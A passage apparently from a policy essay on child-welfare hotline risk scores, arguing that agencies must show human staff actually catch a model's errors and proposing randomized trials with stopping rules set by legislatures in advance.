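None of these results is obviously right. Few people would want software alone to decide whether to investigate a family, even if it made the fewest errors. But it would be strange to withdraw a score that prevents 30 errors only because staff can't correct its mistakes.

The county could avoid this outcome by promising less. If it claims only that the score helps staff, it should have to show that staff do better with the score than without it. But if it answers complaints about the model's flaws by saying that staff will catch them, it should have to show that staff do. The hotline in the example could meet the first requirement but not the second, so the county would have to repair the flaws or defend the tool despite them.

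Such tests take time but are feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 17%, a county would need about 2,600 calls with the score and 2,600 without it. The trial in Northampton County covered almost that many in 14 months. Smaller agencies could pool their cases. Detecting a change in the rate of rare disasters would require far larger trials, and courts would also have to account for not knowing what the people they jail would have done if released.

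A law that required all the evidence before adoption would prevent studies like the most convincing ones so far, which took place in agencies already using a score. Laboratory tests can rule out the worst arrangements, but they can't reproduce a hotline's caseload or a judge's fear of blame. A legislature could allow an agency to use a new tool for a random half of its cases for a fixed period. The legislature should decide beforehand what result would end the experiment, to keep agencies from extending a tool's use before the results are in, as Dane County did.
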